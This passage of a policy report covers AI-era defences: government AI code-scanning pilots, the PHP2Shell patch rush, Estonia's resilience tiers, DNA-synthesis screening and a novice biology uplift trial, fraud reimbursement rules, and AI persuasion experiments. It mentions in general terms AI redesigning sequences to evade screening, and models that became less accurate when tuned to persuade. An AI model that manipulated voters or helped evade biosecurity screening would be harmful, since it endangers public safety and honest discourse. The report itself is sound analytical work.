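The first of two British government pilots supports this. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used AI to search code they had already published. One team had a series of AI agents check each other's conclusions before a person reviewed every finding. Another ran conventional scanning tools first and used AI to work out which results mattered.

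The teams made 407 findings, including some they already knew about and had guarded against. They repaired all of the critical weaknesses and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding the time staff spent checking findings and repairing weaknesses. The centre warns that finding weaknesses isn't the same as fixing them, and staff had far more work than the models' low price suggests.

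The Cabinet Office credits the two pilots with finding more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that government teams can find and repair flaws, but weaker evidence of how quickly they can do it, because the case study doesn't give the time from discovery to repair. The first pilot was also a relatively easy test, since departments had carefully reviewed the code before publishing it. A second phase will include private code, which is more likely to contain the older systems.

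The centre also found that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used, and that many models near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. This partly supports Schneier and is encouraging for governments, because a town council doesn't need access to the most restricted model to start.

### Installing a repair in an emergency

PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, had two critical flaws in October 2026 that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that news of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports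 that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before PHP's developers released a fix.

The developers published the fix on 21 October at 14:00 UTC. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) collects the advice administrators received that day, including temporary settings that might lower the risk. One of PHP's core developers replied that installing the fix was the only real protection. According to Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026), administrators took many websites offline until they could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that limited access.

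*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the patch. Five days after its release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). So the developers and many administrators acted within hours when the danger was obvious and widely reported. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, and nobody has published a reliable count of the sites left unpatched.

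An emergency response like this is hard to repeat often. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another serious flaw on 26 October, which did not get an emergency repair. The first repairs also covered only four recent versions of PHP. If the flaws went back as far as some people believed, owners of old websites had to upgrade PHP before they could install a repair, and upgrading can break a site that nobody has maintained for years. A school with such a site and no technician gets little benefit from a fast repair.

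### Where public money would help

Governments can pay to have AI test the systems of hospitals, schools and utilities. Nine organisations used £13,000 worth of AI in the British pilot, or about £1,400 each. At that rate, a month of testing for 1,000 hospitals would cost about £1.4 million in model fees. But hospitals buy most of their software and have little code of their own to search, so they would gain more from having a model look for weak settings, missing updates and forgotten accounts. The UK's AISI tried this on a test version of its own research platform, and in two weeks it found and fixed several real problems.

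Many of these organisations would also need staff to act on the results. In 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter calling for infrastructure operators to get advanced AI and for governments to spend more on cyber defence. IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) points out that the companies committed no money of their own. Free access to a model would help a large bank with a security team, but a rural water company might get a long list of faults and have nobody to fix them. A government that funds testing should probably budget more for repairs than for tests.

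Utilities also rely on operational technology, the computers that control pumps, turbines and other physical equipment. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration for protecting it. They cover basic security, the use of AI for defence, and ways to keep equipment working through a disruption. The coalition is an industry group, and some of its members sell security for this equipment, so they would profit from the spending it recommends. It based the recommendations on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security field. The roundtables are a reasonable way to learn what operators lack, but they don't test whether the proposed measures work.

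Paying open-source maintainers would address the backlog directly. At the start of November, 4,458 reports from Anthropic had not led to repairs. Semiconductor Engineering estimates that fixing a flaw takes 6 to 40 hours of engineering work. If every report needed a repair, clearing the backlog would take 27,000 to 178,000 hours, or a year's work for about 17 to 111 engineers. At an assumed $150,000 per engineer, this would cost $2.5 million to $17 million, which most rich countries could afford. But money can't immediately produce people who understand a particular library, and new reports will keep arriving, so governments would do better to fund maintainers for years at a time than to pay for one clean-up.

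Another option is to rewrite old code in a language that prevents common mistakes. Most of the flaws in the public records on Anthropic's dashboard come from errors in how a program uses the computer's memory. C leaves programmers to avoid these errors themselves, while newer languages such as Rust rule out most of them automatically. Rewriting a large program used to take so long that few organisations tried it, but two software projects in 2026 suggest that AI has changed this:

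| Project | Size | Time | People and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, a tool for running web software, moved from the language Zig to Rust | About 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | One engineer supervising Claude |
| GitHub's software for running its Copilot agent, rebuilt in Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | About three and a half months | Mostly one engineer, backed by a team, with an AI bill of about $120,000 |

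The first row comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Jarred Sumner, who did the rewrite, and the second from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex. GitHub's engineer thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI bill came to about 15 cents a line. At that rate, the bill for a program the size of curl, which has roughly 240,000 lines, would be about $36,000. Salaries and testing would cost more than that.

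Both projects had engineers who knew the software well and could check the new version against the old one. A government department whose payments system dates from the 1980s may have neither the original programmers nor a complete set of tests, and a mistake in the new version could stop pension payments. A rewrite also doesn't fix weak passwords. Widely used open-source libraries are a better place to start, because many people can check the result and one rewrite protects everyone who adopts it.

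### Choosing what must keep running

All of these measures leave some systems exposed, so governments must also decide which services need to survive a successful attack. Estonia has thought about this since 2007, when a campaign of cyberattacks hit the whole country. Its Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' page *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* presents the 2026 doctrine as a white paper with six policies. The paper's ten co-authors include government officials, an academic, people from two banks and staff of Nortal, a technology company that works for governments.

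The first policy is to define a "minimum viable state", the short list of functions that the country can't do without. Raieste and colleagues argue that a state that defends everything to the same standard defends nothing well. They divide the country's systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Longest tolerable outage | What the state requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Population register, hospital and emergency-line systems, control of the power grid and water, core payments | Minutes | Continuous independent audits and a rehearsed fallback |
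| Regulated essential services | The rest of the health system, taxes and benefits, transport, large banks | Hours to days | Audits required by law and published recovery targets |
| Wider economy | Small businesses, local government offices | No fixed limit | Basic security, enforced through procurement, insurance and consumer law |

A function belongs in the top tier only if its loss would directly threaten something such as life, public order or the settlement of payments within minutes or hours, and if no reduced version of it would be acceptable. Raieste and colleagues want the law to limit the number of functions in this tier, since every ministry will have reasons to include its own services. The state would keep a register of what each function depends on, who supplies it, and what would replace it if the supply failed. The same rule would apply to AI, because a foreign company could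 withdraw a model when the country most needs it.

Fallbacks can range from paper forms to a duplicate system run with an ally. Under the doctrine, the state would rehearse each one on a published schedule, because a fallback that hasn't been tested can't be relied on. Rehearsals cost money and disrupt normal work. A hospital will treat fewer patients on a day when it practises using paper forms, so a health minister may be tempted to postpone the exercise every year.

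The other policies would strengthen the digital identity and record systems that everything else relies on, set an enforceable minimum security standard, and let defenders act within hours under powers granted in advance. The state would also train both ordinary citizens and specialists, and tell the public quickly and honestly about attacks. The programme includes a good deal of regulation, but of operators of essential services rather than AI developers. A regulator could order an unsafe service to stop or switch to its fallback.

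The doctrine draws on nearly two decades of Estonian experience, but it is a plan, and nobody has measured whether its tiers reduce losses from attacks that use AI. Estonia is also small and built many of its public systems to work together, which makes a complete register easier to keep than in a large federal country. The PHP emergency suggests one use for a rehearsed fallback. A clinic that can take bookings by phone and on paper can shut down a vulnerable website for a day while it waits for a repair. Without that fallback, it would have to turn patients away or leave the site open to attack.

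## Biological threats: defences outside the AI model

When PHP's developers published their emergency fix in October 2026, an administrator could protect a website within hours. Nobody can protect a population that quickly. The closest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, which takes months to design, test and manufacture, and which nurses then have to give to one person at a time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first vaccine to pass large trials almost eleven months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast for a new disease, but the virus had already spread around the world. Deaths are also permanent, whereas a hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyber attack.

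A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, whereas an extortionist can run a whole cyber attack from a laptop. This gives defenders an advantage in biology, because governments can act at several points outside the AI model. How much this helps depends partly on how many of the practical difficulties AI removes.

### What AI adds for a novice

In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. The companies had reason to worry, since leading models already beat experts on some written biology tests. But these tests don't measure whether a beginner could do the work after reading a model's answer.

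Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public randomised trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions over eight weeks.

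Five tasks together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
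| What forecasters had expected for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. AI probably helped people grow cells, and those who had it succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

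The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and beginners had trouble noticing these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Someone with training could catch more mistakes, so AI may help a junior biologist more than it helped these novices.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that the models gave them no help. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a single project. A real attacker wouldn't have these advantages and so would be less likely to succeed than the table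 suggests, but AI might also help with the parts that the trial left out.

Models have also improved since the trial. By January 2026, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download, had nearly matched the general ability of GPT-5, the best model in the trial. The most capable models are now far ahead of both. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Computer-based studies are cheaper to repeat with each new model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy attempted written questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds attempted programming tasks. Such studies can measure help with planning and analysis, but not whether a person can keep cells alive. Governments that want to know how fast the danger is growing will need to pay for more laboratory trials, with more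 participants or easier tasks, so that the trials can detect a real effect.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

Many biologists order custom-made DNA online. Companies that screen orders check the customer and use software to compare each requested sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

AI may weaken screening that compares sequences with known threats. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps a dangerous function. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, examined four screening programs whose developers had recently patched them against this problem. Two reliably detected redesigned sequences in fragments as short as 50 nucleotides,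 exceeding the standard in the US framework then in force. The other two also improved after upgrades. Developers can therefore patch this defence much like other software, though Horvitz still considers it urgent to find methods that rely less on resemblance to known threats.

Screening software only helps if suppliers use it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of discovery (0.8 × 0.9), but a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid discovery by ordering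 from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep it unclear which companies might let an order through. A law that covered every supplier would help even more.

Screening looks inexpensive relative to its benefits. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite an analysis for the UK that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect similar results in the United States. Free screening software has also lowered the cost for small suppliers. The estimated benefits depend on how likely an attack is, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of that kind. But even if the analysis overstated the benefits threefold, they would still exceed the cost.

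### The law in the US, the UK and the EU

| Place | Position | Who has to comply | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Anyone with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Bills in both chambers of Congress to make screening a general duty |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance, published in 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Ministers were considering a law in August 2026 |
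| European Union | Screening in a biotechnology bill from the European Commission, as of January 2026 | Nobody until the bill becomes law | A duty across the whole EU |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening services, while the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Screening services will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A person refused by one supplier can try another, and investigators can see the pattern only if someone collects the reports.

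The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. According to NTI, a machine may run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, except for limited offline use under tested conditions.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives three of their views. Kevin Esvelt of MIT is concerned about the exemption for short sequences and about privately funded buyers, whom the policy doesn't cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule for benchtop machines applies only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it. She adds that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to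 do so much work so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on funding.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening in June 2026. AI companies have an interest in rules that fall on another industry, but leaders of American companies that make DNA also signed, and they would bear the cost. Requiring all DNA makers to screen orders would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. The two bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to merge them into one.

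In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* describes good practice, but suppliers don't have to follow it. The Star reports that one option is to amend existing law to make suppliers check their customers and report worrying orders to the authorities. A British law would do little about DNA from countries without a similar law. The evidence on the European bill comes from ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares the three policy options in these places: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding and a general legal duty.

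American rules may have some effect abroad even without a treaty. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories will have to meet the American standard, and Hopkins suggests that this commercial pressure may lead suppliers around the world to adopt screening. The pressure doesn't affect suppliers that don't need American customers.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Screening can't stop a virus that someone has already released or one that comes from nature, so health authorities also need to detect outbreaks quickly. Clinics can test patients with unusual symptoms. Laboratories can also test sewage, because many infected people shed traces of a pathogen before they see a doctor, and some never see one. A standard test checks for one known pathogen. Sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample more broadly and can detect unfamiliar pathogens, but it costs more,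 and a rare virus is hard to find among all the other genetic material in sewage.

If an outbreak doubles every five days, officials who find it 15 days sooner face an eighth as many cases. They also have to trust the warning, and frequent false alarms may make them slow to respond to a real one. If a country tests 100 sites every day and each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, officials will get a false alarm about every ten days. A second, different test on the same sample would remove many of these errors.

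Clinics need a reliable test soon after someone identifies a pathogen. Twist Bioscience's *Genes, planes, and automobiles* describes how Nebraska's public health laboratory developed and checked a test for Andes hantavirus in under 72 hours. Twist sold the laboratory the synthetic DNA it used to check the test, so the company has reason to praise the result. Screening of DNA orders has to be quick for legitimate customers, since a week's delay to Nebraska's order would have left doctors without a test.

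Britain published a new approach to biological surveillance in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The government's £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures is a little under £1 per person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is in worse shape, with a structure that leaves it unable to detect or respond to certain classes of threat. One weak point is the border, where officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Atanda's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026). The officers first need a laboratory to send the material to and rules about who decides what happens next, so better sensors would not solve that problem.

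### Cleaner air and protective equipment

For a disease that spreads through the air, a building can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen. Ventilation brings in outdoor air, filters remove particles, and some kinds of ultraviolet light inactivate microbes. Engineers often estimate the benefit with the Wells–Riley equation, which in simplified form gives the chance that a person in a room becomes infected as

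**P = 1 − e^(−k/Q)**

Here Q is the supply of clean air, and k depends on how much infectious material people breathe out, how fast others breathe it in and how long they stay. If the chance of infection is 20%, doubling the clean air cuts it to about 11%, and tripling it cuts it to about 7%. Each further increase helps less than the one before. The equation assumes the air mixes evenly, so it understates the risk to someone sitting next to an infected person.

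If a portable air filter cost £300, a government could equip 300,000 classrooms for £90 million, plus the cost of electricity and replacement filters. Offices, shops and homes would be much harder to equip because most have private owners, who would pay for the filters while their visitors got much of the benefit. People also catch infections at home and on buses, so infections would fall less across the whole country than in the rooms with filters.

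Respirators, which are masks that seal against the face, can protect workers wherever they go. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of particles in a standard test. Some air leaks in round the edges, so American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted one cuts the particles the wearer inhales to about a tenth. Reusable rubber respirators last for years. If they cost £30 each, a stockpile for five million essential workers would cost £150 million. The stockpile could keep nurses, power station staff and delivery drivers at work through a severe outbreak, when many of them might otherwise stay at home.

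Respirators fail mainly for practical reasons. Workers must try them on beforehand to find one that fits, and a stockpile in a distant warehouse may arrive after the first wave. A government could hand out respirators in advance, but some workers would lose them.

### Vaccines and treatments

Scientists designed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome. Most of the next eleven months went on trials, manufacturing and approval. An AI model that designed a vaccine in an hour would save little time unless these later stages also became faster. Governments can shorten them by testing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, paying factories to keep spare capacity, and agreeing with regulators on how emergency trials will work. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat.

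Even 100 days is a long time when an outbreak is growing quickly. The table starts with 100 cases and assumes steady growth, which in practice would slow as people became immune or stayed at home:

| Cases double every | Cases after 80 days | Cases after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6.6 million | 105 million |
| 10 days | 25,600 | 102,400 |
| 20 days | 1,600 | 3,200 |

If a disease is spreading fast, a vaccine that arrives after 80 days instead of 100 prevents many infections, but slowing the spread prevents far more. If cleaner air and respirators stretch the doubling time from five days to ten, a vaccine that takes the full 100 days will still arrive while the outbreak is small. Vaccines, air filters and respirators are therefore worth more together than separately, and a country that pays only for vaccines could get an effective one only after most people have been infected.

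Treatments can help sooner when doctors already have a drug that works against several related viruses. Britain's new AI laboratory for biological threats, part of the National AI Biosecurity Initiative, will try to speed up vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The laboratory is too new to have results. Hospitals also need beds and trained staff for the months before a vaccine or treatment arrives.

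### Natural pandemics and safeguards on models

王 reports that Gronvall regards DNA screening as one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparations and other measures against future pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. The no-regret argument is strongest here because these measures would also reduce the harm from natural pandemics. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year and would cost a country £500 billion, and that better detection, cleaner air and better vaccines would cut the loss by a tenth. Those measures would save an average of £1 billion a year (0.02 × £500 billion × 0.1) even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon.

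The risk of natural outbreaks doesn't justify everything in a biosecurity budget. Screening DNA orders does nothing against a virus that jumps from a bat to a person, so its value depends on the danger of misuse or a laboratory accident. Preparing only for natural outbreaks would also leave out the possibility that an attacker might choose a pathogen that defeats existing vaccines, or release it in several cities at once.

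Supporters of developer regulation can reply that most of these defences are unfinished, and that safeguards on AI models are worth having in the meantime. The American screening policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and better ventilation will take much longer. The U.S. Senate bill S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes even screening as a "stopgap" while the government builds a fuller system. The Star reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for compulsory third-party testing of AI models, including for the risk that they enable biological weapons.

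This reply is persuasive for closed models. If safeguards halve the number of people who attempt an attack, and screening stops 72% of those attempts, 14% of the original danger remains (0.5 × 0.28). The real figure would probably be higher, because someone determined enough to get past a model's refusals is also more likely to look for a careless supplier. Participants in the Boston trial used models with the filters off, so the trial isn't evidence against safeguards either. It suggests that safeguards on mid-2025 models were blocking a modest amount of help.

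Safeguards can also hinder legitimate research, because a model that refuses questions about viruses may refuse to help someone developing a vaccine. Developers can reduce this problem by giving trusted scientists fuller access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do for the British laboratory.

For open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, the reply instead supports testing each model before the developer publishes its weights. A few months' delay on its own helps less in biology than in software, because defenders can't replace a country's ventilation or build a vaccine factory in that time. But a mistake does more harm, since nobody can recall the weights or the virus. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has reason to ask for such tests now, and to start building the slow defences before any model fails one.

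## Fraud, false content and overloaded public institutions

No known epidemic has come from an AI-assisted weapon, so the case for biological defences rests on trials and estimates. Fraud is common enough that a government can change a rule and then count the losses. AI also makes it cheaper to mislead voters and to swamp public bodies with machine-written submissions. A person who has lost their savings, a voter who believes a false story and a benefits office with a backlog need different kinds of help:

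| Harm | Makes attempts less likely (avoidance) | Makes attempts fail (defence) | Reduces the damage (remedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deceived for money | Checks on advertisers and online sellers | Name checks and delays on risky payments | Freezing stolen money, repaying victims |
| Voters misled | Penalties for impersonating candidates or officials | Media-literacy teaching, advance warnings, labels | Fast corrections from sources that voters trust |
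| Institutions swamped | Limits on submissions, identity checks | Software that groups duplicates | Extra staff, extended deadlines |

### What makes a bank stop a scam

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal deceives someone into making a bank transfer. The victim logs in normally and passes every security check, so a stronger password doesn't help. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, thinks AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). AI helps them write polished messages, send them in bulk and imitate celebrities or the victim's relatives. It is unclear how much of the fraud AI accounts for. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams well documented but found little systematic data on how common they are, and the British loss figures below don't count them separately.

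The stolen money usually goes first to a "mule" account, which criminals use to receive it and pass it on. Both the victim's bank and the bank that holds the mule account could therefore stop the payment. Before October 2024, repayment depended largely on a voluntary code. Banks that had signed it repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, and other firms repaid 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned. The bank with the mule account generally paid nothing. Under the new rule, the two banks split the cost of repaying an eligible victim equally, up to £85,000 per claim.

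To see how this changes a bank's incentives, suppose a monitoring system costs £1 million a year and prevents £4 million in scam losses, all of which would qualify for repayment.

| Bank that buys the system | Yearly saving before the rule | Yearly saving under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' bank that never repaid | £0 | £2 million |
| Victims' bank that always repaid in full | £4 million | £2 million |
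| Bank that holds the mule accounts | £0 | £2 million |

Before the rule, two of these banks would have lost £1 million by buying the system, even though it would have saved their own or other banks' customers £4 million. Under the rule, all three gain. But if the system cost £3 million, no bank would buy it alone, because splitting repayments means each bank would save only £2 million of the £4 million total. Before the rule, a bank that always repaid customers in full would have bought it.

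Banks' behaviour mostly fits this account. Firms that had not joined the old code told Frontier Economics about larger changes than firms that had. One said that the prospect of repaying victims had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

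This is fairly good evidence that the rule worked, but there was no comparison group because the rule applied to every firm at once. Firms with unusually high fraud rates also had the most room to improve, and some might have improved without it.

### Name checks and payment delays

When someone sets up a transfer in Britain, the bank usually checks whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account. This check, called Confirmation of Payee, can expose a criminal who claims to be the tax office but uses a stranger's account. It doesn't expose a dishonest seller who uses their own name, and a good liar can persuade the victim to ignore a mismatch. The largest banks began introducing the check in 2020, so most of its effect probably came before the repayment rule.

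Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, which gives them time to call the customer. Some banks have specialist teams for getting customers to reconsider payments that a criminal has talked them into, which staff call "breaking the spell". Delays matter because money is hard to recover after it leaves. Frontier Economics found that victims' banks have recovered only 16% of the value of repayable claims.

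Delays also affect honest customers. In the year after the rule began, scams took about £116 of every £1 million that people sent through Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers. A bank that delayed every payment would hold up about £8,600 of honest money for each £1 of fraud. If software flagged 1% of payments by value, and these contained half of the fraud, the bank would delay £10,000 of every £1 million, including £58 of fraud, or about £171 of honest money for each £1 of fraud. Better software would delay less honest money, and the repayment rule gives banks a reason to buy it. Nobody has measured how much delays and name checks each contributed to the fall in fraud.

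### Whether the losses have fallen

Frontier Economics estimates that losses were about 21% lower in the year after the rule took effect than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The industry's totals, however, rose. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that losses from this kind of fraud increased 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. They reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

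The difference arises partly because Frontier Economics assigns each scam to the month when it happened, while UK Finance uses the date when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so UK Finance's 2025 total includes thefts from before the rule. UK Finance also counts international transfers and payments by larger companies. In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objected that using the transaction date also gives an incomplete picture, because victims haven't yet reported some recent scams.

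Late reporting explains less of the rise in 2026. The number of cases grew by 25%, and about 69% of cases were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, which buyers usually notice within weeks. The evaluation's data end in September 2025 but already show the number of scams rising again that spring and summer, mainly small ones. The rule therefore probably helped reduce losses at first, but there is no good evidence that the reduction has lasted. Losses might also have grown faster without the rule, especially if AI was making scams more convincing.

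Banks returned £205.7 million to victims in the first half of 2026, or 65% of the £316 million lost. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that 88% was returned in the 18 months to March 2026, but this percentage covers only claims that banks accepted as repayable. The amount returned in that period was also £316 million, by coincidence. The reimbursement rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most payments between a customer's own accounts, and a bank can deduct up to £100 from a claim. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 before parts of the banking industry objected. The lower limit it adopted still covers more than 99% of repayable claims in full.

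Criminals seem to have moved some of their activity to payments the rule doesn't cover. Personal customers' losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though that growth began before the rule.

Whether the rule is worth its cost depends heavily on how much fraud it has moved to transfers abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused all of the growth in losses on transfers abroad, and also prevented some scams that victims haven't reported yet, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. These figures leave out the distress that victims avoid.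 Higher repayment rates also mean that banks repay an extra £39 million a year, which the figures don't count as a benefit because it moves the loss from victims to banks.

Critics of compulsory repayment warned that customers would become careless. Banks have rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator sees no sign of a significant change in behaviour. This is weak evidence against the warning, because only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. More people may take risks as they learn about it.

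Banks also argue that other companies should share the cost. According to Business Quarter, 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through calls and texts, and each route accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to place the toughest duties on the largest platforms. Banks would gain from sharing the cost, but the incentive argument also applies to platforms. A platform that earns money from a fraudulent advert and pays none of the victim's loss has little financial reason to check the advertiser. The Payment Systems Regulator also wants more from technology companies and plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use, according to its *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

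### How far AI can move voters

When false content misleads voters, banks can't reimburse them and no institution records the losses, so researchers rely on experiments. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI-generated content can be as effective in experiments as content written by people.

The largest published study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to each person had a smaller effect. The most successful methods worked by getting the models to use more facts and figures, but they also made the models less accurate. A month after people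 talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved further, by around 10 points.

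Today's models are more capable than the ones in these experiments, so they may persuade better. But the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot about politics, and most voters never would. If a campaign got 2% of voters to have such a conversation and changed the votes of 4% of them, it would change 0.08% of all votes, enough to decide only a very close election. The effect would be much larger if a chatbot that people already use every day favoured one side.

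### Teaching, warnings and labels

Short lessons can help people recognise false news. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%, and some of the gain remained several weeks later. The improvement was 17.5% among highly educated Indians, but the tips had no clear effect in a rural Indian sample.

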